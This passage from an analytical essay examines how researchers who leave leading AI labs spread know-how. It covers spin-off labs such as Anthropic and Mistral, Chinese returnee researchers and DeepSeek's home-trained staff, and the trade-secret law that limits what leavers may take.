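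Leading firms also differ in how many spin-offs they produce. Texas Instruments co-invented the integrated circuit and consistently outsold Fairchild, but Klepper counted only three spin-offs from it and 24 from Fairchild. He suggests that people leave when their employer rejects a promising idea. Outsiders who knew little about the industry had financial control of both Fairchild and Olds Motor Works, which played a similar part in Detroit. Many of the two firms' best people left to pursue plans their employers had rejected.

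### The new AI labs

The table compares seven labs that former employees of leading labs founded or helped found. "First competitive model" means a lab's first model to come close to the leading public models of its time. Anthropic's total comes from *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) and excludes its November 2026 stock market flotation.

| Lab and start | Founders' former roles | First competitive model | Money raised | Distance from the frontier then | Position in late 2026 |
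|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, early 2021 | OpenAI's head of research, its head of safety and policy, and five colleagues | Claude, March 2023 | $141 billion | Behind GPT-4, which came out the same day | Leader |
| Mistral, April 2023 | One researcher from Google DeepMind, two from Meta | Mixtral 8x7B, December 2023 | About €2.8 billion by September 2025 | Level with GPT-3.5, about a year behind | Follower |
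| xAI, March 2023 | Elon Musk, with researchers from DeepMind, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft | Grok-2, August 2024 | Over $30 billion by January 2026 | Close behind | Follower, now part of SpaceX |
| Safe Superintelligence, June 2024 | OpenAI's chief scientist, an OpenAI researcher and a former head of AI projects at Apple | None by the end of 2025 | $3 billion by April 2025 | No model to compare | Unclear |
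| Thinking Machines, announced February 2025 | OpenAI's chief technology officer and several senior researchers | None by the end of 2025 | $2 billion by July 2025 | No model to compare | Four co-founders lost in a year |
| Ineffable Intelligence, around the start of 2026 | Leader of DeepMind's AlphaGo project | None yet | Valuation of $5 billion | No model to compare | Too new to judge |
| Discovery Loop, 2026 | Four Google AI leaders | None yet | $1.2 billion | No model to compare | Too new to judge |

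xAI is the clearest case of a lab that bought its way forward. It had no model of its own in early 2023, and two years later it was training Grok 3 on one of the largest computing clusters in the world. Its researchers knew how to use such a cluster, but few start-ups with similar researchers could have paid for one.

### Anthropic

Anthropic's seven founders were Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Chris Olah. According to inter.capital's *Meet the father of Claude*, Dario Amodei was OpenAI's vice-president of research and his sister was its vice-president of safety and policy. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said the group left OpenAI at the end of 2020. They had been among the first to recognise how reliably models improve with more computing power and data, and had measured the trend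 on models that cost $1,000 or $10,000 to train. They expected it to continue for models costing a billion dollars or more.

Klepper's idea that people leave over a rejected plan only partly fits this case. Amodei said that OpenAI's leaders generally accepted the case for scaling. By his account, the disagreement was over whether they took the dangers seriously enough. He was describing a competitor, so this is only his side of the dispute.

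The founders' published work shows what experience they brought. Five of the seven were among the 31 authors of the GPT-3 paper of May 2020, with Brown listed first and Dario Amodei last. Four had also signed the paper on scaling laws that January. It reported that a language model's average prediction error $L$ falls with training compute $C$ roughly as

$$L \approx \left(\frac{C_0}{C}\right)^{0.05},$$

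where $C_0$ is a constant. Ten times as much compute therefore cuts the error by about 11%. The gain is small but predictable, which matters to anyone deciding whether to spend a hundred million dollars on a single run.

But anybody could read these papers. AI21 Labs, an Israeli start-up with none of GPT-3's authors, announced a slightly larger model in August 2021, fifteen months after the GPT-3 paper. That December, DeepMind described a model more than 50% larger than GPT-3. Size is a poor guide to quality, but a capable, well-funded team could evidently build a roughly comparable model by reading published work. The founders' unpublished knowledge probably saved Anthropic months, perhaps a year, in building its first large model.

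That knowledge was also becoming outdated. If compute needs kept halving every eight months, the field became about ten times as efficient in the 27 months between the founders' departure and Claude's release in March 2023. By then most of the tricks they remembered from GPT-3 would have been of little use. Their judgement about which experiments to trust probably stayed useful for longer, as did their confidence that a much larger model would be worth its cost.

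Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, Anthropic held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the model was and did not want to start a race. Anthropic may therefore have had a usable chatbot less than two years after it was founded, sooner than its position in March 2023 suggests. About a year later, its Claude 3 models matched GPT-4.

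*LLM History Series* puts Anthropic's first funding round, in May 2021, at $124 million. In April 2022 the company raised $580 million, most of it from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and people connected with it. These two rounds paid for the first Claude, and seven unknown researchers probably could not have raised that much before they had a product. Google and Amazon later invested billions and supplied chips.

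Anthropic raised by far its largest sums when it was already among the leading labs. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026) reports that it raised $65 billion in May 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion, passing OpenAI's for the first time. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that its IPO in November raised a record $81.3 billion. By Mowshowitz's figures, the company still had $131 billion of its $141 billion in October, a net use of only about $10 billion. Customers' payments covered much of the rest of its costs. Investors' money may explain Anthropic's survival in its first few years better than it explains its lead in 2026, although the company could not have committed to buy about $800 billion of computing without investors' confidence.

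Some of Anthropic's know-how comes from later research. It developed constitutional AI, a way of training a model to follow a set of written principles, after its founders left OpenAI. Olah had worked on mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, before the company existed, but Amodei said that the work had no commercial value for the first four years. Thousands of people have joined Anthropic since 2021, including some from OpenAI who brought newer methods than the founders had known. It is therefore impossible to trace Anthropic's present models back to what its seven founders knew in 2020.

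Unlike the founders of Thinking Machines, Anthropic's have stayed together, and all seven were still leading the company in November 2026, according to The Week's *Anthropic’s multibillionaire founders* (2026). They also arranged to keep control. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives a company of the co-founders 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters.

### Mistral

Arthur Mensch left Google DeepMind, and Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix left Meta, to found Mistral in Paris in April 2023. They raised €105 million in June and released Mistral 7B, a model with seven billion parameters, in September. It beat a Llama 2 model from Meta nearly twice its size on every test Mistral reported. Mistral released its first public model five months after its founding, compared with more than two years for Anthropic, although a model as small as Mistral 7B takes much less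 work to build.

The founders had worked on two of the most relevant projects in the field. Mensch was an author of DeepMind's Chinchilla paper of 2022, which corrected the scaling laws that Anthropic's founders had published. Both papers asked how large a model $N$ a lab should train with a given amount of compute, and expressed the answer in the form

$$N \propto C^{a}.$$

The earlier paper put $a$ at about 0.73, so a lab with ten times the compute should make its model more than five times larger and use less than twice as much data. The Chinchilla researchers put it at about 0.5, which means making both about 3.2 times larger. They showed the difference by training a 70-billion-parameter model with the same compute as DeepMind's earlier 280-billion-parameter model, which it beat.

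Lample and Lacroix had worked on LLaMA, which Meta announced in February 2023. Its designers took Chinchilla's approach further, training small models on far more text than the Chinchilla rule recommended because small models are cheaper to run. The smallest LLaMA was trained on about 150 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, against roughly 20 under the Chinchilla rule. Four of LLaMA's 14 authors also co-wrote the Mistral 7B paper. Two of that paper's authors, including Mensch, had worked on Chinchilla.

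All of this was public before Mistral existed. MosaicML, an American start-up, used the published information to match the smallest LLaMA in May 2023, three months after Meta's announcement and without any of LLaMA's authors. Mistral 7B was clearly better than the smallest LLaMA, but Mistral attributed none of the improvement to a secret method in its paper. The two design changes it highlighted both came from earlier published work. Mistral did not disclose its training data, however, and the founders' experience may have helped most in selecting and cleaning that data. Mistral could also have trained its model for longer than its competitors trained theirs. Outsiders can't tell how much each factor contributed, because Mistral also kept the amount of data secret.

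In December 2023 Mistral released Mixtral 8x7B, which uses only part of its network for each token and so costs less to run than a model of the same size that uses all of it. It matched or beat GPT-3.5 on most of the tests Mistral reported. Mistral was therefore about a year behind OpenAI, which had launched ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 in November 2022. Mistral had reached that level in eight months, with roughly the resources of a well-funded start-up.

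Mistral has not kept pace since. Its open models must be further behind the leaders than Moonshot's, which lagged by 93 days in early December. The obvious explanation is funding. In September 2025 Mistral raised €1.7 billion, its largest round by then, while Anthropic raised $13 billion. Mistral also concentrated on smaller models and on European customers who wanted an alternative to American suppliers, so it may have had less reason to compete with the most advanced models. But its early record suggests that experienced founders can bring a lab close to the leaders quickly and cheaply, and that the lab then needs far more compute to stay there.

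### Inflection, Adept and Character.AI

Someone who looks only at Anthropic and Mistral could easily overestimate how much know-how founders bring to a new lab. Three other labs had founders who were at least as well known.

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, started Inflection in 2022 with Karén Simonyan, a DeepMind researcher, and the investor Reid Hoffman. The company raised $1.3 billion in 2023 and planned a cluster of 22,000 of Nvidia's best chips. In March 2024 it announced a model that came close to GPT-4 in the company's own tests and took 40% as much compute to train. Less than two weeks later, Microsoft hired Suleyman, Simonyan and most of the staff. It reportedly paid about $650 million, mainly to license Inflection's models.

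David Luan, a former head of engineering at OpenAI, founded Adept in early 2022 with a group that included Ashish Vaswani and Niki Parmar, who had co-written the 2017 transformer paper. Vaswani and Parmar left within a year to start another company. Adept raised about $415 million to build AI that operates software for a user. In June 2024 Luan and several colleagues joined Amazon, which also licensed Adept's technology. Adept said that continuing as before would have meant spending much of its attention on raising money for its models.

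Noam Shazeer, who also co-wrote the transformer paper, left Google in 2021 and founded Character.AI with Daniel De Freitas, who had worked with him on Google's chatbots. Millions of people used its service to talk to invented characters. In August 2024 Google rehired both founders and reportedly paid about $2.7 billion in a deal that included a licence to the company's technology. Character.AI kept running its service but began to rely more on other companies' models.

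Inflection and Character.AI could clearly build good models, so a lack of know-how does not explain what happened to them. Neither they nor Adept had enough income to keep paying for larger training runs, which Microsoft, Amazon and Google could fund from their existing businesses. Bad business choices may have mattered as much as the price of compute, since Anthropic faced the same prices and found customers.

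These cases also show a weakness in judging founders by whether their firms survive. In his calculations for car makers, Klepper stopped tracking a firm when another company bought it, rather than counting the purchase as a failure. This is reasonable, because buyers often want successful firms. But under a similar rule, Inflection, Adept and Character.AI would not count as failures, although none still competes to build the most capable models. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that, until DeepSeek, only three to five companies could produce frontier models. Many more companies had founders from leading labs.

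### Does a departure add capacity or move it?

When people leave a leading lab to found a rival, the number of skilled researchers stays the same at first. The old lab loses some of its most experienced staff, and the new one spends months rebuilding tools that already exist. Axios notes that frequent departures interrupt projects and unsettle the colleagues who remain. The two labs then repeat many of each other's experiments in secret. They also compete for the same chips. In a year when manufacturers can't make enough, every chip the new lab rents is unavailable to another lab. This suggests that departures mostly move capacity between labs and waste some of it.

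Fairchild's history is the best evidence on the other side. In 1980 four of its spin-offs, including Intel and AMD, together held 32% of the American semiconductor market, while Fairchild held 7%. Fairchild had never held more than 13%, so its former employees cannot simply have taken its sales. Klepper infers that they must have done some things differently. A company can pursue only so many ideas, and its managers are bound to reject some good ones. But market share doesn't show whether sales were new, and the spin-offs may have taken some of theirs from other companies.

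OpenAI did not visibly stall after the Anthropic founders left. It finished pre-training GPT-4 in 2022, less than two years later. Nobody can say whether it would have finished sooner if Brown, Kaplan and the others had stayed. Anthropic, meanwhile, raised money from investors who might never have put it into OpenAI, particularly Google, which was competing with OpenAI. It also worked on things that had received less attention at OpenAI. Amodei said that other companies adopted similar policies within a few months after Anthropic published its responsible scaling policy, which requires stricter safeguards for more capable models.

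The answer depends largely on how much the two labs' work overlaps. Suppose that a lab's rate of discovery grows with the number of its researchers $n$ as $n^{0.7}$, because people in a large organisation get in each other's way. If a tenth of the staff leave, the two labs together produce

$$0.9^{0.7} + 0.1^{0.7} \approx 0.93 + 0.20 = 1.13$$

times as much as the single lab did, provided that they discover different things and each can use what the other finds. If the new lab only rediscovers what the old one already knows, the field produces 0.93 times as much. The exponent is a guess, but a wide range of values gives the same pattern: a gain if the labs explore different ideas and share them, and a loss if they work in secret on the same ones.

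Labs used to publish more, so a departure in 2020 was probably better for the field than a similar one would be today. Anthropic published its work on interpretability, but like its competitors it keeps many training methods private. New labs that say they will take a different route, such as Ineffable Intelligence, have the best chance of adding something to the field, though they are also more likely to produce nothing. When a start-up's founders end up back at a large company, their departure has mostly moved people around. Shazeer, for example, went from Google to Character.AI, back to Google and then to OpenAI in less than five years.

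A new lab gives know-how another place to spread from, whatever its effect on the overall pace. At the end of 2020, nearly all the people who had built GPT-3 worked at OpenAI. A few months later, a lab trying to catch up could also hire some of them from Anthropic. Each lab their colleagues have founded since has added another group of employees who know how a leading lab works.

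## Returnee researchers and the Chinese labs

A lab in Beijing or Hangzhou that wants to recruit from a rival usually needs a returnee, most often from the United States, whereas a researcher in San Francisco can join a rival lab without moving house. The founder of Moonshot is a returnee, as are senior researchers at ByteDance and Tencent. DeepSeek has competed with all three companies using staff who mostly trained in China, so returnees can't fully explain how Chinese labs stay close to the leaders.

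### What a returnee brings

Many returnees go home straight after a doctorate. They have learned, often from some of the best supervisors in the field, to design experiments and to tell a promising result from a fluke. They also keep friends abroad who can tell them years later which ideas people are excited about. But they may never have worked in a leading lab, except as interns. Someone who goes home after several years at OpenAI or Google brings the same knowledge as any other recruit from a leading lab, including which experiments failed.

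As with any recruit, the methods a returnee remembers lose value from the day she leaves her old lab, because the Chinese lab keeps improving without her help. After two or three years, nearly all of them are too old to save the Chinese lab any time, but her general skill and contacts are still useful.

American officials once tried to exploit this effect. Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology, lost his security clearance in 1950 because the government suspected him of communist sympathies. Officials kept him in the country for five years, partly so that his knowledge would go out of date, and then let him leave for China. Any secrets he knew were probably out of date by then, but his training was still useful, and he went on to lead China's missile programme.

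Some know-how also reaches China before the researcher moves back. CSET's *Gao Huajian and the China Talent Returnee Question* describes eminent scientists who had worked with Chinese institutions for years before returning, through dual appointments and hands-on help with research. The date of such a scientist's return is a poor guide to when their knowledge reached China.

### Who stays and who goes back

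For a long time, nearly all Chinese researchers who earned AI doctorates in the United States stayed there. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that through 2018 nine in ten remained for at least five years after finishing. MacroPolo, the Paulson Institute's think tank, studied 2,800 Chinese researchers who had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, over about a decade. It estimated that about three-quarters of them worked outside China, most of those in the United States.

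MacroPolo's later Global AI Talent Tracker was more systematic. It took a random sample of 175 of the 1,428 papers at NeurIPS 2019 and looked up all 675 authors, using the country of each author's first degree as a stand-in for origin. Of these authors, 59% were at American institutions and 11% at Chinese ones. Even among those with a Chinese first degree, 56% were at American institutions and only 37% at Chinese ones. When MacroPolo repeated the study for 2022, the American share of all authors had fallen to 42% and the Chinese share had risen to 28%.

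Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, followed up the 2019 sample for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. The sample included 100 people with a Chinese first degree who were studying or working at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three had gone elsewhere. The return rate was therefore under 2% a year. This is the best available evidence on returns in AI because Sheehan and Zhuang followed the same people over time instead of comparing two different groups.

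The sample had only 100 people, so the true share of returnees could be anywhere from about 5% to 18%. Sheehan and Zhuang also classified employers by where they were headquartered, so a researcher at Microsoft's lab in Beijing could count as being at an American institution. Everyone in the sample had published at a top conference by 2019, so by 2025 many probably had permanent jobs and families in the United States, which makes them a poor guide to what a 25-year-old will do.

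A headcount also gives every returnee equal weight. Of the ten who left, five became professors at leading Chinese universities, two took senior posts at large technology companies and two founded start-ups. One of the founders, Yang Zhilin of Moonshot, probably did more for Chinese language models than the other nine combined.

*Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang of the Carnegie Endowment, traced the careers of about 10,000 NeurIPS 2025 authors, using the histories that researchers enter themselves on the conference's submission site. Of these authors, 41% worked in China and 34% in the United States, according to Stan's *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (2026). In 2022, the shares were 27% in China and 46% in the United States. Among authors with a Chinese first degree, 69% now work in China, up from 57% in 2022, according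 to 凤凰网's *华盛顿邮报：全球AI精英六成来自中国，最强论文也都出自中国* (2026), a Chinese summary of Ma's Washington Post article.

It is tempting to read these figures as a wave of people going home. But China also produces a larger part of the field than it used to: 57% of the 2025 authors took their first degree there, against 46% three years earlier. Combining these shares with the stay rates gives the proportion of all authors who had a Chinese first degree and worked abroad, in 2022 and in 2025:

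$$0.46 \times (1 - 0.57) \approx 0.20, \qquad 0.57 \times (1 - 0.69) \approx 0.18.$$

The share of China-educated authors working abroad therefore fell only from 20% to 18% of the total, while the share working in China grew from 26% to 39%. The conference has grown fast, so the number of China-educated authors abroad has probably gone up. China's gain therefore can't have come mainly from a reduction in the group abroad. Much of it must be people who never left, though the published shares don't separate them from people who went abroad for a degree and came back.

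The size of the swing is uncertain too. Ma and Yang could trace only 40% of the conference's 25,677 authors, and their 2022 figure for the United States is four points higher than MacroPolo's. A bigger problem is that NeurIPS authors may be the wrong people to count, because the data may leave out people who know how leading labs train their models. The top two workplaces in the 2025 ranking, Peking and Tsinghua, are both universities. The Economist points out that Chinese academics often need conference papers to win promotion, while leading American researchers increasingly work in secretive labs.

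Press reports count the more prominent moves directly. Index.vn, summarising the Financial Times, reports that more than 30 AI researchers left the United States for China within 12 months, and calls this a surge. I would expect a number of that size even if the old rate still held.

According to figures cited in a KrASIA summary, 38% of the top AI researchers at American organisations in 2022 had graduated from Chinese universities. If the same share holds for the 2025 authors, roughly 1,300 of them did, and more than 20 of those would return to China in an ordinary year. The change is clearer at the start of careers, as the share of Tsinghua's engineering students who apply for American doctorates fell from 50% to 20% after the pandemic, according to the same summary.

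### Yang Zhilin, Wu Yonghui and Yao Shunyu

Yang Zhilin graduated from Tsinghua in 2015 and finished a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in 2019. By then he had interned at Google and Meta and co-written two influential papers on language models, Transformer-XL and XLNet. Apple wanted to hire him, but he went back to China, according to The Straits Times' *Why the US is losing Chinese AI stars* (2026). Between finishing his doctorate and founding Moonshot in 2023, he spent much of his time on an earlier start-up in Beijing, Recurrent AI. Sheehan and Zhuang incorrectly give 2023 as the year of his return.

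Yang is a poor example of a returnee who brought home a leading lab's current methods, because four years passed between his doctorate and the founding of Moonshot. GPT-3 did not exist when he left Carnegie Mellon. If compute needs kept halving every eight months, the field's methods became about fifty times as efficient in that time. Hardly anything he saw as an intern could have saved the company time in 2023. His training and judgement were still good, and his published work must have helped him raise money. He may be the most successful returnee in the field. Investors valued Moonshot at $35 billion in the summer of 2026, according to 凤凰网's *彭博社：中国人才不再迷恋美国，AI天才们正成群结队回家* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg article.

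Wu Yonghui spent about 17 years at Google, where he led work on machine translation and later worked on the Gemini models. In early 2025 he left Google DeepMind to lead basic research at Seed, ByteDance's model-building group. Someone that senior knows which research directions a lab is backing and which it has dropped, though he probably remembers fewer of the detailed settings than the engineers who worked for him. ByteDance published a strong reasoning model, Seed-Thinking-v1.5, in April 2025, too soon after his arrival for him to have contributed much. His effect on later models is hard to separate from that of ByteDance's money, chips and large existing staff.

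Yao Shunyu was a hands-on researcher when he left OpenAI for Tencent. He had studied at Tsinghua and then at Princeton, where he co-wrote ReAct, a method that has a language model alternate between reasoning and using tools. He joined OpenAI in 2024 and worked on its agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Press reports placed him at Tencent in September 2025, and in December Tencent named him its chief AI scientist. OpenAI had launched its first agents early in 2025, so competitors could already see what they did. Yao could also give Tencent an idea of how OpenAI had trained them and what it planned next, and his knowledge was only a few months old.

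Tencent also hired from ByteDance. Nearly 70 technical specialists left ByteDance's Seed group within a year, and about 30 of them went to Tencent, according to ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026). They included Feng Jiashi, who had led Seed's research on vision and now heads Tencent's multimodal team. If Tencent's models improve, outsiders won't be able to tell how much is due to Yao and how much to these hires. Some of the 30 may also have brought Tencent what Wu had taught them at ByteDance. Once one Chinese lab has learned a method from a returnee, ordinary job changes can spread it to the others.

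### DeepSeek's home-trained staff

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in a July 2024 interview, translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, that nobody on the team behind its V2 model had come back from overseas. Most were recent graduates or doctoral students near the end of their studies. He said that one of them set out to design an alternative to the usual attention mechanism, and that a team then spent months getting it to work. The resulting design used only 5% to 13% as much memory as the common one, and the paper impressed researchers in Silicon Valley. The design is hard to explain as know-how that somebody brought home from abroad.

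Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, used publication records to study DeepSeek's workforce. Of the 223 people credited on DeepSeek's first five papers, they found 211 in OpenAlex, an open database of research, and had affiliations for 201. Of these, 111 (55%) had only ever had Chinese affiliations, and 49 (24%) had had an American one at some point. For 31 of the 49, the American stay lasted a single year. Their June 2026 update for the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, covers seven papers and 356 people, and the pattern is similar. Of the 271 people with known affiliations, 145 had purely Chinese careers and 80 had some American tie.

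The American figures are probably much too high. In *Accuracy Assessment of OpenAlex and Clarivate Scholar ID with an LLM-Assisted Benchmark*, Zhao and Chen (2025) found that OpenAlex has trouble separating scholars with identical names, and Chinese researchers' names are often identical when written in Latin letters. One "Zhiguo Zhang" had three unrelated sets of employers. Zegart and Johnston's list of American institutions linked to DeepSeek's authors includes Boston Children's Hospital, the drug companies Pfizer and Amgen, and a maker of fuel cells. They also record Liang as moving back and forth between China and the United States, although ChinaTalk describes his background as entirely local.

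A search by hand produced different results. College Towns' *Where Did the DeepSeek Team Go to University?* covers the 18 core contributors to the paper on R1, DeepSeek's first major reasoning model. The search found the education of 12, all of whom had studied in mainland China or Hong Kong. Zegart and Johnston credit Zhenda Xie with eight years at the University of California, Los Angeles and a scientific society, but the search found that he took both his degrees in China. DeepSeek's other authors had a few real foreign ties, including doctorates from Texas and Australia.

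Merging people who share a name mostly adds foreign affiliations that a person never had, so the true share of purely Chinese careers is probably above 55%. Two other errors inflate the share. OpenAlex takes affiliations from papers, so it can miss an internship or a master's degree that produced no publication. The author lists also include people who were not researchers, such as the 30 data annotators and 17 business and compliance staff on the V3 paper, who had less reason to study abroad.

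On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek and Moonshot both announced reasoning models that they said matched OpenAI's o1. Moonshot's founder had trained at Carnegie Mellon and DeepSeek's at Zhejiang University. Two companies are a tiny sample, and DeepSeek had backing from a hedge fund that owned 10,000 advanced Nvidia chips. Still, the timing suggests that a lab can come within a few months of the leaders without returnees, though DeepSeek might have been faster with some.

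Staff who trained in China also had access to foreign know-how. Daya Guo, a core contributor to R1, did his doctorate in a joint programme with Microsoft Research Asia, an American company's lab in Beijing, and Xie was an intern there. They could read the same papers as everyone else, and a lab can distil another lab's model without hiring a returnee.

A returnee with recent experience might have helped most with data. In an unofficial and unconfirmed transcript of a 2026 investor meeting, translated by Momentum Works, Liang attributes the gap with American labs mainly to high-quality annotated data, which Chinese labs had worked on seriously for only about half a year. If the transcript is genuine, someone who had done post-training at OpenAI could have told DeepSeek much earlier what kind of data to collect. Liang apparently also called the shortage of AI talent temporary, because people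 can learn the work in two or three years. Returnees save Chinese labs less time when the labs can train their own staff quickly.

### Visas, pay and travel

The Trump administration has made it harder for American companies to hire foreign researchers, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). Stan reports that the administration has also proposed a fee of $103,265 for new H-1B visas, the usual permit for skilled workers. That is a small sum for a lab that pays an engineer millions, but a large one for a university or a young start-up. Since 2020 the government has also restricted students from Chinese universities with military links. Two of the 12 R1 contributors in the College Towns search took their first degrees at one of these, Beihang University, so they might not have been able to do a doctorate in America even if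 they had wanted to.

Research funding has also become less certain. The National Science Foundation pays for much American computer science research, and in 2025 the White House proposed cutting its budget by more than half. Congress kept most of the money, but students choosing a doctoral programme that year could not have known it would.

Chinese employers pay much better than they used to. ChinaTechNews puts the top packages at 20 million yuan a year, about $2.8 million. Headhunters in Beijing are offering Silicon Valley pay to Chinese-born staff at Meta, Google and OpenAI, according to *China's Top Tech Minds Are Increasingly Heading Home* (2026), a summary of a Wall Street Journal report. But some of OpenAI's top researchers could earn more than $10 million, so pay alone probably won't attract the people who know the most. Many returnees have personal reasons. One researcher, who studied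 at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology before joining Zhipu, another leading Chinese lab, said on a podcast that he came back for his wife.

The state also offers incentives to return. Its best-known recruitment programme, the Thousand Talents Plan, began in 2008 and offered scientists abroad money and research posts in China. Shenzhen now gives eligible returning entrepreneurs up to a million yuan, and a Beijing development zone offers housing, offices and capital. These sums are small compared with a large company's salary, so they probably matter more to professors and founders than to someone leaving OpenAI. Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer prosecuted over copied files, had applied to a talent programme, but most applicants to such programmes just want a job or a grant.

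China has also introduced a visa for foreign scientists, with little success so far. For every 30 Chinese AI researchers in the United States in 2025, only one researcher in China had moved the other way, according to The Straits Times. For now, Chinese labs that want people who have worked at American labs have to rely mostly on returnees.

Leaving China may be getting harder for AI staff. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. Another news outlet reported that some DeepSeek employees had handed over their passports. Both reports relied on unnamed sources. Such limits would make it harder for American labs to recruit Chinese staff, but they would also keep those staff away from conferences where they might learn something. A Chinese researcher in California who hears about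 the limits may also hesitate to go home, since she might not be able to leave again.

Many researchers still move from China to the United States. Among AI researchers working in the United States, the share with a Chinese first degree rose by four percentage points between 2022 and 2025. According to a leaked list, half of the first members of Meta's superintelligence group came from China. The Economist found that 15% of 483 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 had at least one degree from a Chinese university. These researchers also bring know-how with them. At Microsoft's lab in Beijing, Kaiming He helped to invent residual networks, a design that nearly all large models now use. He is now a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and also works for Google DeepMind.

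### Suspicion of Chinese-born researchers

An American lab worried about its secrets may want to deny Chinese-born researchers access to them, or stop hiring these researchers. Critics argue that this drives away people who would have stayed. Simon (2026), in a brief for the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours diplomatic restraint, argues that restrictions on academic exchange risk weakening the American talent base more than they harm China.

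Chinese researchers in the US have had reasons to feel unwelcome. American prosecutors brought a series of prominent cases against Chinese scientists, and Sheehan and Zhuang note that many collapsed. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42% said they felt racially profiled by the US government. Border officials have questioned Chinese graduate students and refused some of them entry, according to MIT Technology Review (2024).

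Yet 87 of the 100 researchers in the Carnegie sample were still at American institutions after six years of this suspicion. It has evidently not driven most established AI researchers to China. It may have done more to discourage students from coming to the United States, but the pandemic and better jobs in China also discouraged them, and nobody has separated the effects.

By the Carnegie figures, a lab that dismissed 100 such researchers to stop about ten of them from taking its methods to China over six years would lose the work of around 90 who would have stayed. More than ten of those dismissed might then go to China, and they would leave immediately, while their knowledge was still fresh. Return rates don't measure the separate risk that an employee passes on secrets while staying in her job.

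People who feel unwelcome at one American lab can also move to another. A second researcher whose name is written Yao Shunyu in English, a physicist by training, left Anthropic for Google DeepMind in 2025. He cited Anthropic's public statements about China as one of his main reasons.

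## What law and contracts stop a leaver from taking

When the physicist Yao Shunyu moved from Anthropic to Google DeepMind, he could lawfully use the general skill he had gained at Anthropic but none of its trade secrets. In some countries, a contract could have barred him from joining DeepMind for a year. California doesn't allow such contracts, so labs there rely on trade-secret law, money and limits on what each employee can know.

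### General skill and trade secrets

An engineer who has learned to rescue unstable training runs is free to use that skill for any employer, but she is not allowed to reveal the exact data mixture of her old lab's next model, which is a trade secret. Much of what she knows falls between the two, such as a rule of thumb for setting the learning rate that she worked out herself from the lab's confidential experiments. To classify such knowledge, judges consider how specific it is, whether others in the field have it, and how much of it came from the employer rather than from her own ability.

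Leavers can break the law even if they take no files, though they often assume otherwise. Most American courts treat a memorised secret like a copied one, and copying mainly makes the theft easier to prove. The results of failed experiments can also be trade secrets if they were expensive to obtain and would save a competitor money. In theory, then, the law can bar a researcher from telling her new team that her old lab spent six months on an approach and gave it up. In practice, she can argue for a different approach without anyone knowing why.

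AI labs should have little trouble showing that their most valuable knowledge qualifies as a trade secret. *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, a commentary from the Boston law firm Beck Reed Riden, concludes that the weights of leading models and the unpublished methods used to train them comfortably meet the legal definition.

### A civil claim and two crimes

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets the owner of a trade secret sue in federal court. The owner must prove that the information is a trade secret, that the owner took reasonable measures to protect it, and that the defendant wrongfully acquired, disclosed or used it. A company acquires a secret wrongfully by stealing it, by inducing someone to break a duty of confidentiality, or by taking it when the company knows, or has good reason to know, that someone else obtained it in one of those ways. A competitor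 does not violate the Act by discovering the same method independently or working it out by studying a product.

The owner must also show that competitors could not easily have found the information by lawful means. A federal appeals court threw out a $40 million verdict in a dispute between two electronics companies because the trial judge had put the burden of proof on the wrong side, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Erases Comet's $40M Trade Secret Verdict*. This requirement could matter a lot in AI, where labs often find the same methods within months of each other.

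Under the Act, a judge can't keep someone out of a job merely because of what she knows. Some states, however, let an employer argue that a former employee will inevitably disclose its secrets if she takes a very similar job elsewhere. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* explains that California's courts reject this argument because, in their view, it would turn every confidentiality agreement into a ban on working for competitors.

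The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 created two crimes, one of which is theft of trade secrets. To prove it, prosecutors must show that the defendant knowingly took or received a trade secret without permission, meant it to benefit someone other than its owner, and knew or intended that this would harm the owner. The secret must also relate to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison for each count.

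*Economic espionage* also requires the defendant to have intended or known that the theft would benefit a foreign government or somebody acting for one. An engineer who takes files to a private start-up in Beijing may therefore not have committed it. Prosecutors don't have to prove harm to the owner. The maximum prison sentence is 15 years. Prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer, with both economic espionage and trade secret theft.

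### xAI v. OpenAI

The best-known attempt to hold an AI lab responsible for what its recruits took has failed so far. In the summer of 2025, eight engineers and executives left Elon Musk's xAI, nearly all of them for OpenAI, and xAI sued OpenAI in September.

Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi's claims of trade secret theft* (2026) describes what the leavers allegedly did. One engineer, Xuechen Li, was accused of uploading all of xAI's source code to a personal cloud account. Another allegedly copied files to his own device, including a recording of a meeting in which Musk discussed future plans. Both had exchanged encrypted messages with the same OpenAI recruiter around that time. Two other leavers admitted keeping work chats on their own devices. One tried and failed to open an internal xAI document about data centres after starting at OpenAI. xAI did not accuse two of the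 others of taking anything.

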